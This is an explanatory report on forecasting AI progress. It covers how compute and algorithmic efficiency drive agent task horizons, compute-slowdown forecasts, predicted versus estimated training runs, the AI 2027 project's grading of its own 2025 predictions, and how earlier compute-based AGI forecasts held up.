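The delay also depends on whether a company is at the frontier or copying an existing capability. Companies that copy can improve their efficiency much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a median improvement of 16-fold a year for catching up, and 60-fold by another way of averaging. At 16-fold a year, the 13-month delay shrinks to eight months.

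### Task horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if algorithms do depend on compute. They forecast the time horizon of AI agents, a measure from METR, which tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

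In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of research:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Training and experimental compute are assumed to grow together, and both compute and the horizon have grown at steady rates, so the forecast reduces to a proportion:

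future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, the horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's press-reported spending projections to 2030. They converted dollars into FLOP, assuming hardware would keep getting cheaper at its past rate, and extended the 2029–2030 growth into later years. In this projection, OpenAI's compute stays close to its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

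| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, half completed | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks, half completed | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% completed | about 7 years |

The harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single straight line on a logarithmic scale explained about 91% of the variation within the families, although progress levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for this raised the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The comparison supports the link between training compute and the horizon, but it doesn't test the more disputed assumption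 that algorithms depend on compute.

### Could algorithms improve without more compute?

The main objection to that assumption is that algorithmic progress also depends on the work of researchers, and AI systems might increasingly do that work. If they took over much of it, research labour could grow very quickly, and algorithms could keep improving after compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model rules this out by assumption.

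They did test the effect of human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, research labour would have to grow roughly five- to tenfold a year to cancel the slowdown. A company couldn't hire that fast, but it might run that many more copies of an AI researcher. Those copies and their experiments would also need compute.

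Some evidence supports the assumption. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, came from innovations that help more as compute increases. With less compute, the same ideas would then produce smaller gains, regardless of the number of researchers.

The assumption of steady past growth is weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post on an earlier forecast, points to a bend in the time-horizon trend around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. If the horizon began growing faster without a matching rise in compute growth, the ratio the forecast relies on is not constant.

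### Predicted training runs and published estimates

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's training runs would use 10^27 FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10^27 by February 2026 and 2 × 10^28 by March 2027. The largest run with a published estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to a summary of Epoch AI's findings from mid-2026. That is about half of the first prediction and an eighth of the second.

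There appears to be no official or research-organisation estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, so larger runs may have taken place in secret. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Even that would be a third the size of the run Dean expected by February 2026.

Dean was nearly right about how many chips the leading company would have, so he more likely erred in how he expected it to use them. He assumed that training runs would take 40% of its compute in 2024 and 2025, and research experiments only 4% to 5%. OpenAI put much more emphasis on experiments in 2024. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Dean counted generating training data separately and treated all the training in a period as one run.

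GPT-5 is the clearest example of training compute not keeping pace with hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to match the growth between earlier GPT models. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which was released about six months earlier.

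Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. New post-training techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. With competitors close behind, OpenAI did not have time to run the experiments and collect the data needed to apply these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

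OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 because developers would soon exhaust the easy gains from post-training. No estimate of GPT-6's training compute has been published, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Epoch was right.

### AI 2027's first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and concluded that the quantities it had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run, which the group thought had not grown much since GPT-4.5.

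The average depends on the weight given to compute predictions. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute, and giving each prediction equal weight raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. The forecasters preferred the lower figure because they wanted to track capabilities, which they consider harder to predict than compute.

| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
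| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| METR's time horizon for 80% of tasks | A curve published with the scenario | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |

The time-horizon result is open to dispute because the published curve contained an error. Against a corrected curve, the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace. But readers in April 2025 saw the faster, uncorrected curve, so the lower score is the fairer one for the published forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 72% when the forecasters made their prediction. They expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5.

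Respondents to a survey analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also expected too much on that test. They predicted 88% by the end of 2025, but AI Futures Project reports that the actual figure was 81%.

The group then used the grades to revise its dates. In AI 2027, AI systems go from fully automating coding to far surpassing people during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, delaying its end by about a year.

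### Does hardware set the pace?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) make the best statistical case for hardware in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated the effect of training compute on scores in a test of knowledge and reasoning from the effects of release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5.

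Their data also show that the link between compute and capability can be loose for individual models. After allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

The frontier result also depends on where the data end. The last leading model in the comparison is GPT-4.5. A few months later, GPT-5 outperformed it on many useful tasks with less compute. A study ending with GPT-5 would probably have attributed a smaller share to compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the tenfold saving from new post-training techniques equaled almost a year and a half of growth.

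Hardware is therefore a better guide to progress over several years than over one or two. Differences in technique cannot easily outweigh growth in compute by a factor of thousands, but over a shorter period a new technique or a different use of the same chips can easily matter more. A shortage of data can also weaken the link between hardware and progress. According to the forum post on model sizes, a model of 2028 will have 4.5 times too little data, which could waste part of its extra compute.

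A long-range forecast can be accurate about spending and hardware prices but still go wrong when converting compute into a date for AI capabilities. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford the training compute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. She put the date in the 2050s, and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model put it in 2043. Astral Codex Ten finds that both were close on spending and the falling price of computation, but that they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year when it actually tripled each year. Cotra had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition and said she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

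According to the blog, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold implied by the two forecasters' assumptions. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives about 12-fold actual growth and 2.5-fold assumed growth for Davidson's model. In both sets of figures, algorithms account for more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Correcting the inputs brings Davidson's date forward to 2030. Because 2030 has not arrived, this shows that an input was wrong but not that the model gives the right date when its inputs are right.

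### How much direct evidence there is

Forecasters have far more evidence about how accurate hardware predictions are than about how accurately people predict what AI systems will do with that hardware. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts and independent tests of its influential models. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it.

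The few checks that exist are recent and mostly informal. The forum post *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as still open and two as too early to grade. Being on track is a weaker result than having come true. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues estimate cannot be checked until compute growth slows, which they do not expect before about 2028.

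AI 2027 comes closest to testing the whole chain, because it starts from suppliers' plans and ends with dates for AI capabilities. So far, its forecasters have graded their own predictions, using one year of results and a handful of capability measures. A harder test comes in early 2027, when the scenario predicts that AI systems will write code better than the best human programmers.
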